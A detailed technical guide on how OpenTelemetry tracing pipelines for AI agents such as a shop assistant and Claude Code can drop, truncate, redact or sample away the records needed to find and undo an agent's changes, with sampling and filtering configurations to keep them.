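The agents in this example keep working throughout the outage, as OpenTelemetry intends. OpenTelemetry allows a bad setting to stop the application at startup, but after that it forbids any telemetry error, not just a failed export, from making the application fail. When something goes wrong inside an API call, the library must return a "no-op" object, which accepts further calls and does nothing. The shop's code could therefore open a span for an address update, attach the order number and close the span without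 raising an error or creating a record.

The library should log the errors it suppresses, and developers can install their own error handler. OpenTelemetry suggests stricter handling in test environments to expose incorrect calls and bad settings. But an export runs in the background, usually after the tool has finished, so even a handler that stopped the agent at the first export error would stop it after the tool had changed the address.

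An audit log may need the opposite rule. If the log is unavailable when an agent tries to delete a customer's file, the tracing rule lets the deletion go ahead without a record. Under the audit rule, the tool runs only after the log confirms that it has stored the entry. A fault in the log then stops work, which may be acceptable for deleting a file, since that can usually wait an hour, but not for blocking a stolen bank card. The rule can therefore differ from tool to tool, for example between reads and deletions.

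### Queues and retries in the Collector

If the program sends its spans to a Collector on the same machine, a platform outage doesn't necessarily fill the program's own queue, because the Collector accepts the spans and has to hold them instead. The Collector's network exporters share one layer of code for this, which Dash0's *Batching, Queuing, and Retries in the OpenTelemetry Collector* describes as handling batches, queues, retries and timeouts.

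The Collector's queue is in memory by default, so the length of outage it can absorb depends on the volume of data. ClickHouse's *Ensuring reliable OpenTelemetry ingestion at scale* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the database company collects 50 million events per second. ClickHouse began with the standard arrangement of a small Collector on each machine that forwards data to a shared group of larger ones, called gateways. The compressed data came to 10 gigabytes per second, so buffering a one-minute database outage would have taken about 600 gigabytes of memory. ClickHouse found it uneconomical to absorb even the shortest outages this way and built a pipeline that stores the data in Amazon S3.

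Few agent operators have this problem. At 100 spans per second and an assumed five kilobytes per span, one minute of data takes up 30 megabytes. A restart is the greater danger for them, because it empties an in-memory queue of any size. A queue on disk survives the restart, but it can still fill up, and the exporter can still discard data after its retries run out.

Retries can also create duplicates. If the platform stores a batch but the network fails before the confirmation reaches the Collector, the Collector sends the batch again, because it has no way to distinguish a lost confirmation from a lost batch. The platform may then hold two copies of the same address update. Both copies have the same span identifier, so software can safely remove one. Two real updates would normally have different span identifiers, and deleting one would hide a change. Anyone who counts actions before reversing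 them should therefore count distinct span identifiers.

### The end of the batch processor

The Collector has a batch processor separate from the one in the agent's program. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating the Collector Batch Processor* (11 November 2026) announced its retirement. It had been in the Collector since the project began in 2019, and many installations use it. Splunk's *Batch processor* says the company's version of the Collector includes it in the default configuration.

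*告別 Batch Processor* (雷N, 2026), a Chinese-language study of the source code, explains how the Collector's batch processor could lose data without the sender knowing. The processor places incoming data in a small memory buffer and immediately reports success. If the export later fails, it writes a warning to the Collector's own log and discards the data. The agent's program has already received confirmation, so it has no reason to send the spans again. A Collector crash also erases whatever is in the buffer.

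The batch processor also creates a problem for agent traces because it counts spans and ignores their size. 雷N gives an example setting of 8,192 spans or 200 milliseconds per batch, and notes that many receiving systems refuse messages above four megabytes. Web-request spans of 200 bytes fit easily, but spans that contain prompts and tool results can be far larger. At 100 spans per second, a 200-millisecond batch contains 20 spans, which reach the limit if each is 200 kilobytes. Turning on content capture to make traces more useful may therefore cause the receiving system to refuse whole batches.

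The replacement moves batching into the exporter, after the queue, so it can measure batches in bytes and keep the queue on disk. The `block_on_overflow` setting makes the sender wait for space when the queue is full, and `wait_for_result` makes it wait to learn whether the export succeeded. Dash0 says that with a disk queue, the Collector stores the data before it confirms receipt, so stopping the process cannot lose it. This protects data only after it reaches a Collector with such a queue. The small Collectors beside each application are expected to keep their queues in memory, because giving each one a disk would be expensive, and disks are recommended for the gateways.

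According to 雷N, most major exporters will use the new batching by default from version 0.171.0, due in February 2027, and version 0.177.0 will remove the old processor in May. Until an operator migrates, a confirmation from the Collector may mean only that the spans reached its memory.

### Detecting a gap

OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which events enter a service, pass through a processing stage and reach storage. Every service is running and error rates are low, but one transfer silently drops events. Comparing the number of events that leave one stage with the number that arrive at the next would reveal the fault, which checking each service separately would miss.

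*OTel Collector metrics* (Praveen K B, 2026) recommends monitoring the Collector's counts of accepted and refused spans, the state of its export queue, and its uptime, which returns to zero after a restart. A rising count of refused spans is a clear warning, but a fall in accepted spans may only mean that the agents had nothing to do, so it needs to be compared with the activity the applications themselves report. The Collector's health check cannot replace these metrics, because it only confirms that the program responds and can succeed while the export queue is filling.

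Losses inside the agent's program need their own counters. OpenTelemetry's *Self-Observability* recommends that OpenTelemetry libraries report on their processors and exporters, but the specification is still in development, and experimental measurements are off by default. Reports made during startup and shutdown may also go missing, which limits their value after a crash. OpenTelemetry's *Self-Observability Supplementary Guidelines* describes sending these reports through a separate pipeline. A separate pipeline is worth the effort because a warning about lost spans is of little use if it waits in the same blocked queue.

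If the shop's programs created 20,000 spans on a Tuesday, and the Collector accepted all of them but the platform stored only 19,880, the missing 120 were lost after the Collector accepted them. The comparison should count distinct span identifiers at the platform, because 120 duplicates could hide the loss of 120 originals. A search can also miss stored spans after an attribute is renamed, so *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026) recommends regular checks that dashboards still cover the data they should.

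Totals can show that something is missing, but an investigator has to look inside the traces to find out which action it was. With content capture on, each tool request in a model's output should have an `execute_tool` span with the same call identifier. If the span is absent but the next model call includes the tool's result, the tool ran and its span went missing. If the result is absent too, the agent may have crashed, or the tool may never have started.

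None of these checks will find an action that left no trace, such as a call from code without instrumentation. To find one, the investigator needs a record from outside the tracing system. If the order system lists 41 address changes by the agent and the traces contain 40 successful updates, one change is unaccounted for. This comparison works only if the agent has its own account in the order system. If it signs in as an employee, its changes are mixed with that person's, and the totals no longer show whether a trace is missing.

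## Prompts, arguments and results that are left out or cut short

A span can reach the platform and still lack the order number or file path that a person needs to undo an agent's action. Developers decide whether to record prompts, arguments and results. If they do, the text passes through several programs on its way to storage, and any of them may shorten it.

### Whether and where to record content

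OpenTelemetry describes three patterns for the instructions a model receives, the messages sent to it and the messages it returns:

- Record none of the text. This is the default.
- Record the text on the span. OpenTelemetry suggests this where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules that apply, for example in testing before release.
- Store the text elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this in production when the volume is large or the data is sensitive.

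The stated reasons for omitting or truncating this content are storage cost, regulation and access. Storage cost rises quickly because each model call includes the conversation so far. If a run makes 20 tool calls and each adds 5 KB to the conversation, they add 100 KB of distinct text, but the model calls that follow them have a total of 1,050 KB of input. Recording that input on spans stores the same text many times.

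More people can usually read traces than can read customer records. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) notes that anyone with access to a trace can read content stored on its spans. Kröhling's *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (2026) lists developers, support engineers, vendors and AI agents among those who can query telemetry platforms. Storing this content separately lets the shop keep its customers' addresses from most of these people while they continue to use the traces.

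Defaults vary by product. PromptLayer's tracing product captures supported message content unless the developer opts out. Anthropic's trace export for the Claude API defaults to "Metadata only". Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) advises web agencies to leave full content off until their client agrees in writing.

Even when content capture is on, the trace may not contain the text. The library described in OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util* lets Python developers record content on spans, on events, on both or on neither. An event here is a log record linked to a span, and the platform may store it separately. Someone who opens only the trace could wrongly conclude that nobody recorded the arguments.

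### The upload hook

A developer can store content elsewhere by supplying an upload hook, a function that receives the content of each model call from the instrumentation. The hook also receives the span, so it can save the text and write a reference to it on the span. It can also change the messages. If the instrumentation records content on spans as well, OpenTelemetry recommends that it do so after the hook has run, using the changed version. A team could therefore upload the full text to a restricted store and leave a masked copy in the trace.

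Support for hooks is optional, but where a hook exists, instrumentation should call it even if the tracing system discards the span. A team that keeps one trace in ten could then store the content of every model call, but nine in ten of its stored conversations would have no trace pointing to them. To find those conversations, the team would need another index, such as one by conversation identifier.

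The Python version of the hook runs when a model call completes. By default it queues up to 20 uploads and drops new ones when the queue is full. As with failed span exports, OpenTelemetry logs any error in the hook instead of passing it to the application.

In April 2026 the conventions had no standard form for the reference. OpenTelemetry had left a "TODO" to document a common approach, and Wang found no official release by late August. The names differ between products. Google Cloud uses `gen_ai.input.messages_ref` and `gen_ai.output.messages_ref`, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses `body_ref`, so a program written to follow one kind of reference will not find the other.

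Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* describes a setup in which the span, a log entry and the message files must all survive for someone to read the messages from a trace. The instrumentation saves the messages as files in a storage bucket, sends the span to the trace service, and sends a log entry with the file references to the logging service. When someone opens the span, the trace viewer uses that person's permissions to look up the log entry and then the files. A person without access to the bucket gets a permission error.

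Google Cloud recommends keeping the files for as long as the log entries, which last 30 days by default. If the shop deletes files after seven days, the references in its log entries are broken for the remaining 23. A reference can also break because someone deleted a conversation, or because software wrote the reference and then dropped the upload. An investigator can't tell from a broken reference which of these happened, but can tell that the text existed.

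### Tool arguments in the message history

The settings for message content and for tool arguments are separate. If a developer records messages but not tool arguments, the `execute_tool` span for the address update has no order number, but the output of the model call before it does, in a form like this:

```
{
  "type": "tool_call",
  "id": "call_7Qd2",
  "name": "update_address",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "48213", "address": "14 Mill Lane"}
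}
```

The input to the next model call repeats this request and adds the tool's result under the same identifier. Google Cloud provides a database query that extracts the identifier, tool name, arguments and response from stored messages. An investigator could add a filter on the tool name to list every address update in a period. Field names need care here too, because the example in the April conventions puts the tool's output under `result`, while the Python library and Google Cloud use `response`.

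Message history can also include calls to tools that the application didn't run. Some model providers run tools such as web search or a code interpreter on their own servers. The Python library has message types for these calls and their results, so the history may record them even though the application had no tool execution to trace.

But the history contains what the model requested, which may differ from what ran. Anthropic notes that a permission check in Claude Code can rewrite a tool's input, so the parameters on the decision event can differ from those on the result event. The parameters recorded when the tool ran are better evidence for reversing what the tool did.

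The content recorded as a response also varies. Claude Code's event for the model's replies includes only text and leaves out tool requests. An administrator who relied on reply logging to record file changes would get the agent's explanations but not the tool arguments.

### Limits on the length of recorded text

The setting `OTEL_ATTRIBUTE_VALUE_LENGTH_LIMIT` can limit the length of attribute values in OpenTelemetry's library, and it has separate versions for spans and log records. If a library can store content on spans only as one long string of JSON (the text format of the example above), cutting the string at a fixed length removes the closing brackets. A person can see that the text stops abruptly, but a program that expects valid JSON may reject the whole value, including an order number near the start. Instrumentation may have its own option to avoid this by shortening individual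 messages while keeping the surrounding JSON valid.

Honeycomb suggests filtering sensitive content in the Collector before it reaches the platform. Many receiving systems also limit messages to four megabytes, and the platform may then apply its own limits to each record or value.

These are the documented limits for Claude Code, Google Cloud Logging and the Python upload hook:

| Product and record | Limit | What happens above it |
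|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tool arguments on events | 512 characters per value and about 4,000 in total | Claude Code shortens the text |
| Claude Code, tool content on spans | 61,440 units by default | Claude Code shortens the text, marks the cut and records the original length |
| Claude Code, full model requests and responses on events | 61,440 units by default | Claude Code shortens the text, marks the cut and records the original length |
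| Claude Code, full model requests and responses saved to disk | None | The event gives the path to the complete file |
| Google Cloud Logging, one log entry | 256 KiB | The service discards the entry and returns an error |
| OpenTelemetry's Python upload hook | 20 queued uploads by default | The hook drops new uploads |

Google Cloud's *Instrument generative AI applications* adds that individual fields have limits. If an entry is within the overall size limit but one field is too long, the logging service shortens that field and the request can still succeed, in which case the program that sent the entry gets no error.

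By default, Claude Code cuts text at 61,440 units of the UTF-16 text encoding, in which most characters take one unit. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that this default suits platforms that cap values at 64 KB. If the library has a lower limit, Claude Code shortens the text so that both it and the "TRUNCATED" marker fit within that limit. Otherwise the library could cut off the marker.

A platform that limits text by bytes could still cut it again. Most Chinese characters take one UTF-16 unit but three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for stored text. A value of 61,440 such characters takes 180 KB, nearly three times a 64 KB cap. The second cut might remove the marker, but Claude Code also records the truncation flag and original length of tool content in separate attributes, which would survive.

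### An agent overwrites a 200 KB file

Suppose Claude Code manages a shop's price list, a file with 10,240 lines of 20 characters each, or 200 KB. The agent reads the whole file and then replaces it with a new version of the same length. The next day, the shop finds that many of the new prices are wrong.

The settings determine how much of the new version the record contains. Tracing in Claude Code is in beta and off by default. The table assumes that an administrator has turned tracing on, also exports events, and has kept the default length limits. Each row adds a setting to those in the rows above it.

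| Setting | What it adds to the record of the write |
|---|---|
| Tracing and events only | The tool's name, the time and the size of its input |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` | The file's path and up to 512 characters of the new text, or about 25 lines |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1` | Up to 61,440 characters of the new text, or about 3,070 lines |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` set to save files in a directory | The complete new text, inside a saved model response |

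With the first three settings, the longest copy of the new text covers 30% of the file. Claude Code attaches a truncation flag and the original length, so a reader can tell that the rest is missing. With tool details alone, the best clue is the input size, which Anthropic includes on the result event regardless of the content settings. The size would be about 210 KB here, because JSON writes each line break as two characters. A reader who sees that figure beside 512 characters of text can tell that most of the text is missing.

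To undo the change, the shop needs the old prices. The trace may contain them, but only because the agent read the file first. With tool content on, the trace includes up to 61,440 characters of the old file, so the shop could restore about the first 3,070 lines and would need a backup for the other 7,170.

The roughly 3,070 recovered lines of prices look like a complete price list, so a person or program could copy them over the current file and delete the remaining products. Anyone restoring from a trace should first compare the length of the recovered text with the recorded original length.

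If the administrator had saved full requests and responses to disk, the request after the read would contain everything the read returned, and the shop could restore the whole file. Claude Code also adds a line to an index for each successful response, which helps someone find the right files. But the files are in a directory the administrator chose, and the event holds only a path. If that directory was on a temporary machine, the text may have been lost when the machine was deleted.

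Several other cases leave less to work with:

- The agent overwrites the file without reading it. None of the settings captures the old prices, however high the limits.
- The agent reads the file twice and nothing has changed between the reads. Anthropic says that Claude Code records no content for the second read, so the investigator has to go back to the first.
- The write fails partway, for instance because the disk is full. Claude Code records this content only when a call returns successfully, so the file may have changed while the span has no copy of the text.

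The shop can also use the copy of the new text to check, before restoring the old file, whether an employee has corrected any prices since the agent's write. Restoring the file would erase those corrections. With 30% of the new text, the shop can check only the first 30% of the file. A hash, which is a short code computed from a text, would cover the whole file, because almost any change to the text produces a different code. The common SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters, well within every length limit in the table, so a developer could record one for each write.

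The arguments a tool takes also affect what a trace keeps. If the agent had changed three prices with an editing tool that takes the old passage and its replacement, each call's arguments would have included the old price. At 20 characters a line, both passages would fit within the 512-character limit. Overwriting the file to make the same changes would leave no old prices in the arguments.

A log service that limits the size of the whole entry can lose even more data. Suppose a different agent makes the same change, and its instrumentation records each model call as one event in Google Cloud Logging. The model call between the read and the write has the old file in its input and the new file in its output, so its entry exceeds 400 KB. The service would discard the entire entry, including the short fields it would have kept if the developer had left content capture off.

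### Redaction and reversal

Operators also remove sensitive values deliberately. Removing a password seldom makes an action harder to undo, because the password does not identify what the agent changed. Kröhling describes a bank where every span from a service contained a password. The bank could delete the password from every span and still know what the service had done.

At another organisation, Kröhling found customers' phone numbers in telemetry, and those numbers also served as keys for money transfers. Masking them would protect customers' privacy, but if an agent sent money to the wrong person, it would also hide who received it.

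Pattern-based rules can miss private data and hide useful data. Kröhling found personal data and secrets in so many forms that a single pattern or list of attribute names would catch only a fraction of them. A pattern for Brazil's eleven-digit personal tax numbers could also mask eleven-digit order numbers.

A partly masked value still narrows down which record changed. If the address update shows order `48***`, there are 1,000 possible orders, and the order system's history may show that only one of them changed in that minute. If three changed, the shop has to ask customers or look for other evidence.

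An operator who wants to hide order numbers and addresses can replace them with hashes, replace them with reversible tokens, or delete them:

| Method | Can a reader tell that two spans concern the same order? | Can anyone find the order? | Can anyone restore an old address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes | Yes, by hashing possible order numbers | No |
| Reversible token | Yes, if each order keeps the same token | Yes, with access to the lookup table | Yes, with access to the lookup table |
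| Deletion | No | Only with other records | No |

An investigator can find an order from its hash by hashing every order number in the order system and looking for a match. Anyone else who can read the trace can do much the same by trying all 100,000 possible five-digit order numbers, which takes a computer only moments, so a plain hash gives little privacy. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops people without the key from doing this, but if the shop loses the key, it can no longer match hashes to orders.

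Deleted records are harder to identify from a hash. If the agent deleted a customer whose identifier was an email address, that address is no longer in the customer list to be hashed, and there are too many possible addresses to try them all, so the investigator needs an old copy of the list. Similarly, an investigator can use the hash of a previous value, such as an old address, to confirm that a backup holds the right one, but can't compute the value from the hash.

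A reversible token is a random code that stands for the original value. Software stores each code with its value in a protected table, where people with permission can look up the value. Reversible tokens are the best option for undoing changes, because they work for old values as well as identifiers, and the employees who correct orders usually have permission to see those values anyway. The table then becomes part of the record. If the shop deletes the table after 30 days but keeps its traces for a year, the older tokens can't be used to recover the original values.

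Hiding a tool's name can also make a change harder to reverse. When Claude Code records a permission decision about a tool from a user-configured MCP server, it gives the tool's name as `mcp_tool`. The event's parameters include the real name only if the administrator has turned on tool details. If the shop's order system were connected this way and tool details were off, `get_order` and `update_address` would look the same in those events, and an investigator would need the spans or the order system's own records to tell which calls changed anything.

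## Sampling and filtering

An operator who captures the full arguments of every tool call may still deliberately discard most of them. Sampling keeps some traces and drops the rest, mainly to save money. Filtering drops particular kinds of records, such as all spans from health checks.

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* justifies sampling much as Dapper's engineers did, arguing that 1% or less of the traces in a busy system often repres
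 the rest very well. *Sampling*, from the monitoring software company Grafana, recommends sampled data for studying overall performance and health but warns that it does not give a complete picture. If a shop keeps 10% of its traces and finds three cancelled orders among them, it can estimate that its agent cancelled about 30, but the estimate does not identify the other 27 or so orders it would need to reinstate.

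### Head sampling

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins. For the address update, it works like this:

1. Before the `invoke_agent` span starts, the OpenTelemetry library passes the trace identifier, the span's name and its initial attributes to a sampler.
2. The sampler decides whether to keep the trace, and the library records the decision as a flag in the context.
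3. When the agent later starts the `execute_tool update_address` span, the sampler reads the parent's flag and makes the same decision.
4. If the agent calls another program, the flag travels in `traceparent`, so that program can follow the decision too.

In step 2, a sampler that keeps a fixed share of traces can use the trace identifier as its source of randomness. OpenTelemetry's newer probability sampler treats the last 14 digits of the identifier as a number and keeps the trace if that number is at or above a threshold. At a 10% sampling rate, the threshold is 90% of the way up the range. The identifier in the earlier `traceparent` example ends in `c4a1905f3e6d27`, which is about 77% of the way up, so a 10% sampler would drop that trace and a 25% sampler would keep it.

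By default, the library keeps every trace that starts in its own program and otherwise follows the parent span's sampling decision. A team that never changes this setting may therefore lose traces without realizing it. Suppose customers reach the shop's agent through a website that traces 1% of its page requests. The `invoke_agent` span is then a child of the web request's span and inherits its sampling flag. The shop loses the traces of 99% of its agent runs because of a rate that another team chose for page loads.

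The order system's owners may also set their own sampling rate instead of using the agent's. OpenTelemetry has been working on consistent sampling so that services can do this and still get complete traces. If the agent samples at 100%, the order system samples at 10%, and both use the same random number, the agent also keeps every trace that the order system keeps. The other 90% of address updates still have the agent's tool span but lack the order system's spans, which might have shown the database write.

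### The chance of keeping every change

One mistake can extend over several traces. nathanfhh (2026), in *Day 21｜用 OpenTelemetry 幫 AI 審查跑一次 Profiler*, explains that Claude Code opens a new trace for each user prompt, so a session with several prompts can produce several traces with the same `session.id`. If a sampler keeps each trace independently with probability p, and the changes are spread over k traces, the chance that all of them survive is p^k:

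| Share of traces kept | Changes in 1 trace | Changes in 3 traces | Changes in 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | About one in a million |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 82% |

For a 95% chance of keeping all 20, the shop would have to keep 99.7% of its traces, which saves almost nothing.

Finding out that something went wrong is much easier. Even at a 10% sampling rate, there is an 88% chance of keeping at least one of the 20 traces. On average two are kept, which gives the investigator good evidence of a problem but a record of only a tenth of the changes.

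Developers can have all the traces in a session kept or dropped together. OpenTelemetry lets an application supply its own random value at the start of a trace, and samplers that support this feature use that value instead of the trace identifier. If the application derives the value from a hash of the session identifier, every trace in the session gets the same sampling decision. At a 90% sampling rate, this raises the chance of a complete record for a 20-trace session from 12% to 90%, but the other 10% of sessions leave no traces.

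### Tail sampling

Tail sampling postpones the decision until spans have arrived, usually in the Collector:

1. The Collector groups incoming spans in memory by trace identifier.
2. It waits for a set time after the first span of a trace.
3. It checks the spans it has against the operator's policies, which can test for errors, total duration or the value of an attribute.
4. If at least one policy selects the trace and none orders it dropped, the Collector forwards all the spans. Otherwise it discards them.

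All spans of a trace must reach the same Collector, so large installations add a first layer of Collectors to send each trace to the right one.

According to Honeycomb's *How Adaptive Tail Sampling Works in the OTel Collector* (2026), operators want adaptive tail sampling because a fixed rate of one in 100 keeps only 1% of errors, and the traces engineers need during an incident are the most likely to be gone. tianpan.co's *Trace Sampling for Agents* similarly argues that nobody can tell when a run starts whether it will fail, get stuck in a loop or cost four dollars. It recommends keeping every run that ended in an error or timeout, cost an unusual amount or scored badly on a quality check, along with 1% to 5% of healthy runs.

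These rules are good for debugging, but an agent that deletes the wrong order usually does so quickly, cheaply and without raising an error. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* specifies that instrumentation should leave a span's status unset unless there is an error, so the span for deleting the wrong order has the same status as the span for looking up the right one. A quality check would catch the mistake only if it compared the deletion with the customer's request.

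Suppose a shop keeps every run with an error and 5% of the others. Its agent completes 10,000 runs in a month, and in 40 of them it enters a wrong address without raising an error.

| Type of run | Runs | Runs kept on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in an error | 200 | 200 |
| No error, correct result | 9,760 | 488 |
| No error, wrong address | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 690 |

The shop stores 93% fewer traces and keeps every error for its engineers. It also loses the traces of 38 of the 40 wrong addresses on average, with a 13% chance of losing all 40. Some of the 200 failed runs it keeps will have changed nothing.

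Honeycomb's new adaptive sampler for the Collector is designed to treat rare and common traffic differently. If the agent almost never deletes an account, a sampler that uses the tool's name could keep most of the deletion traces. It would not help with the wrong address updates, because they use the same tool as thousands of correct ones.

### A forty-minute run

pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the documentation for the Collector's tail sampler, gives a default wait of 30 seconds and a default limit of 50,000 traces in memory. When the memory is full, each new trace pushes out the oldest. These settings suit web requests, which usually finish within seconds.

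Suppose a coding agent works for forty minutes and finishes a model or tool call every few seconds. The Collector decides whether to keep the trace after receiving spans for about half a minute, just over 1% of the run. The `invoke_agent` span is still open then, so it has not been sent. A policy that keeps slow traces doesn't help, because the Collector measures duration from the spans it has received, which cover only about 30 seconds.

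The Collector applies its first decision about a trace to later spans for as long as it keeps that decision in memory. With 50,000 places in memory, it keeps a decision for forty minutes if fewer than about 21 new traces arrive per second. The shop's policy keeps traces with errors and 5% of the rest, so a forty-minute run with no error in its first half minute has a 95% chance of being dropped. The Collector then discards the rest of the run too, even if a command fails in minute 20.

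At 100 new traces per second, the Collector discards each decision after 500 seconds. By default it then treats the next span as the start of a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and decides again. The forty-minute run gets five decisions, starting at roughly minutes 0, 8, 17, 25 and 33. The 5% rule gives the same result each time because it depends on the trace identifier, but the error rule may not. If the agent deletes a folder in minute 10 and a command fails just after minute 25, the Collector may keep only the spans from minutes 25 to 33. An engineer who opens that trace will find the failed command but not the deletion.

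Above about 1,670 new traces per second, the memory fills in less than 30 seconds and the Collector discards traces before deciding whether to keep them. Grafana's version of the tail sampler has the same defaults and an option to wait for space instead of discarding old traces. If an operator has also set a maximum trace size, long runs with captured content are among the first to be dropped. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* lists counters for traces that the Collector dropped too early or because they were too large, and a measurement of how late spans arrive.

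The operator can extend the wait to forty-five minutes and configure the Collector to decide sooner when the root span arrives, so that short runs leave memory soon after they end. Even if every trace stayed for forty minutes, ten new traces per second at tianpan.co's estimate of 25 kilobytes each would use about 600 megabytes. Captured file contents could multiply that figure, and a Collector crash would lose every trace still in memory.

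The Collector can also store trace identifiers for longer than it keeps the spans. It has separate lists for kept and dropped traces, both off by default. The first list protects the rest of a run once the Collector has decided to keep it. With the second, a run dropped in its first minute stays dropped even if the agent deletes something in the last minute.

### Current settings and advice

Monitoring products differ in their defaults and recommendations. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends head sampling that follows the parent, to prevent traces in which only some services kept their spans. SigNoz, a monitoring platform, illustrates tail sampling with a policy that keeps errors. Honeycomb gives an example with two rules. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, from the AI application development platform MLflow, recommends combining head and tail sampling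 in most production systems but makes an exception for agents.

| Product | Setting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry library | Keep every trace that starts in the program | Default |
| Grafana's tail sampler | Wait 30 seconds, hold 50,000 traces | Default |
| OpenSearch | Keep 10% of new traces | Example |
| SigNoz | Wait 10 seconds, hold 50,000 traces, keep errors | Example |
| Honeycomb | Keep errors, with a 10% target in a second rule | Example |
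| MLflow | Do not sample model and agent calls | Recommendation |

The default settings for sampling at the start of a trace therefore favour keeping everything, and operators lose records through the settings they add. An engineer who copies an example sampling rate of 10% from a guide to web services loses the records of about nine in ten of the agent's changes.

MLflow's exception for agents conflicts with tianpan.co's recommendation to keep 1% to 5% of healthy runs. Trace volume explains the difference. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces per second and avoiding it at tens of small traces per second or fewer. The product that tianpan.co describes as moderately busy produces 500,000 traces a day, or about six per second. By the same post's estimate, an agent trace is about 50 times the size of an ordinary one, so the load is closer to 290 ordinary traces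 per second. That is still well below 1,000, and it amounts to 12.5 gigabytes a day. Many operators could keep all of it for at least a short time. At ten million traces a day, they would have 250 gigabytes a day, and the argument for sampling would be much stronger.

### Filtering coding-agent telemetry

Filtering works on individual records, so an operator can remove parts of a trace and keep the rest. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), published in October, describes a coding agent's telemetry as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026) describes a working setup from the same month, in which a team sends its Claude Code and GitHub Copilot telemetry through a Collector that filters and hashes it before storage.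 The purpose was to find out which shared plugins people used and what each repository cost. File contents and old values aren't needed for this, so a filter designed for that purpose could remove everything a person needs to undo an edit.

An operator who wants to shrink a coding agent's telemetry has several obvious candidates for removal, and each could matter later:

| Dropped data | Reason for dropping it | What the person undoing a change loses |
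|---|---|---|
| Successful file reads | A coding agent makes a great many | The old text of a file that the agent then overwrote |
| Tool arguments | They take up most of the space | The path of the file, or the command |
| Very short tool calls | They don't explain why a run was slow | Deletions, which may take only milliseconds |
| Permission decisions | Most of them are routine approvals | Evidence of whether a person approved the action |
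| Session identifiers | There are too many different values to chart | The link between traces from the same session |

The first row is the easiest mistake to make, because someone might carefully keep all the writes and drop the reads as harmless.

The Collector's filter processor drops a record if any one of the listed conditions is true, according to Honeycomb's documentation. An operator who wants to drop file reads that took less than 50 milliseconds might mistakenly write two conditions, one for reads and one for short calls. The filter would then drop every read, however slow, and every short call, including deletions. To drop only the short reads, the operator has to combine both tests in a single condition.

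If the filter removes tool arguments before the tail sampler runs, no sampling policy can use those arguments to tell a deletion from a directory listing. Placing the filter after the sampler avoids this.

Different agents also need different filters. In the setup that Tech Adventures in Business Central describes, Claude Code sends metrics and events, while Copilot sends traces and metrics. A team that filters out events because it already has traces would keep Copilot's record of individual actions but lose Claude Code's.

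### Recognising a write when its span starts

Operators could write sampling policies for changes as easily as for errors, keeping every trace in which the agent changed something and sampling only the rest. With head sampling, the sampler would have to identify a write from the information available when a span starts. Anything the instrumentation adds later, including a new name for the span, can't affect the decision.

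At the start of a run, a sampler cannot tell whether the agent will change anything, because the model has not yet requested any tool. The span name is something like `invoke_agent shop-assistant` whether the customer is about to ask a question or cancel an order. The attributes that OpenTelemetry says instrumentation should supply for sampling at the start of a model call don't show what the agent will do with the answer either. These are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port.

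The tool span is more promising. A span must have a name when it starts, and the conventions put the tool's name in it. The result depends on the tool:

| Name at the start of the span | Can the sampler recognise a write? |
|---|---|
| `execute_tool update_address` | Yes, from a list of tools that change things |
| `execute_tool get_order` | Yes, the same list rules it out |
| `execute_tool run_command` | No, the command could list a folder or erase it |
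| `execute_tool query_database` | No, the query could read or delete |

For the last two tools, the sampler would need the arguments to tell whether a call writes, but these are often missing and may show only the name of a script. The safe choice is to treat every call to these tools as a write.

Recognizing a listed tool does not ensure that its span is kept, because the span inherits the sampling decision made for the run. Developers can replace the part of the sampler that handles children of dropped spans so that it keeps calls to the listed tools. The platform would then receive an `execute_tool update_address` span, but not its parent or the earlier `get_order` span, which may have held the old address.

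It is better to base head sampling on the agent instead of the action, because the shop knows in advance which agents have tools that can change anything. OpenTelemetry gives an example sampler that always keeps checkouts, never keeps health checks and keeps 10% of everything else. The shop could write a similar rule that keeps every run of an agent that can change orders, and only a sample of runs from agents that just answer questions.

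### Keeping every trace with a write

A tail sampler can examine tool spans before it decides, so it can keep only the runs in which the agent actually used a write tool. The operator could list the write tools by name, but the list would be out of date as soon as a developer added `cancel_order`. It is safer to list the tools that only read and keep any trace with a call to something else:

```
- name: keep-possible-writes
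  type: ottl_condition
  ottl_condition:
    error_mode: ignore
    span:
      - 'attributes["gen_ai.operation.name"] == "execute_tool" and
         attributes["gen_ai.tool.name"] != "get_order"'
```

The policy keeps a trace if at least one span meets the condition. If the shop forgets a tool, it then uses some extra storage instead of losing a record.

In the earlier example, suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 runs include a write, and errors are equally common in runs with and without one. If the shop adds this policy to its existing ones, it keeps about 3,480 runs instead of 690, including all 40 with wrong addresses. That takes five times as much storage, but the shop still keeps only about a third of all runs.

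With the default wait, the policy misses a write in minute 20 of a long run for the same reason that the error policy misses a failed command. Developers can avoid this by adding an attribute that makes the Collector keep the trace. The example configuration on pkg.go.dev uses `app.force_sample` for this. The attribute has to be on a span that finishes early, not on the `invoke_agent` span, which arrives last.

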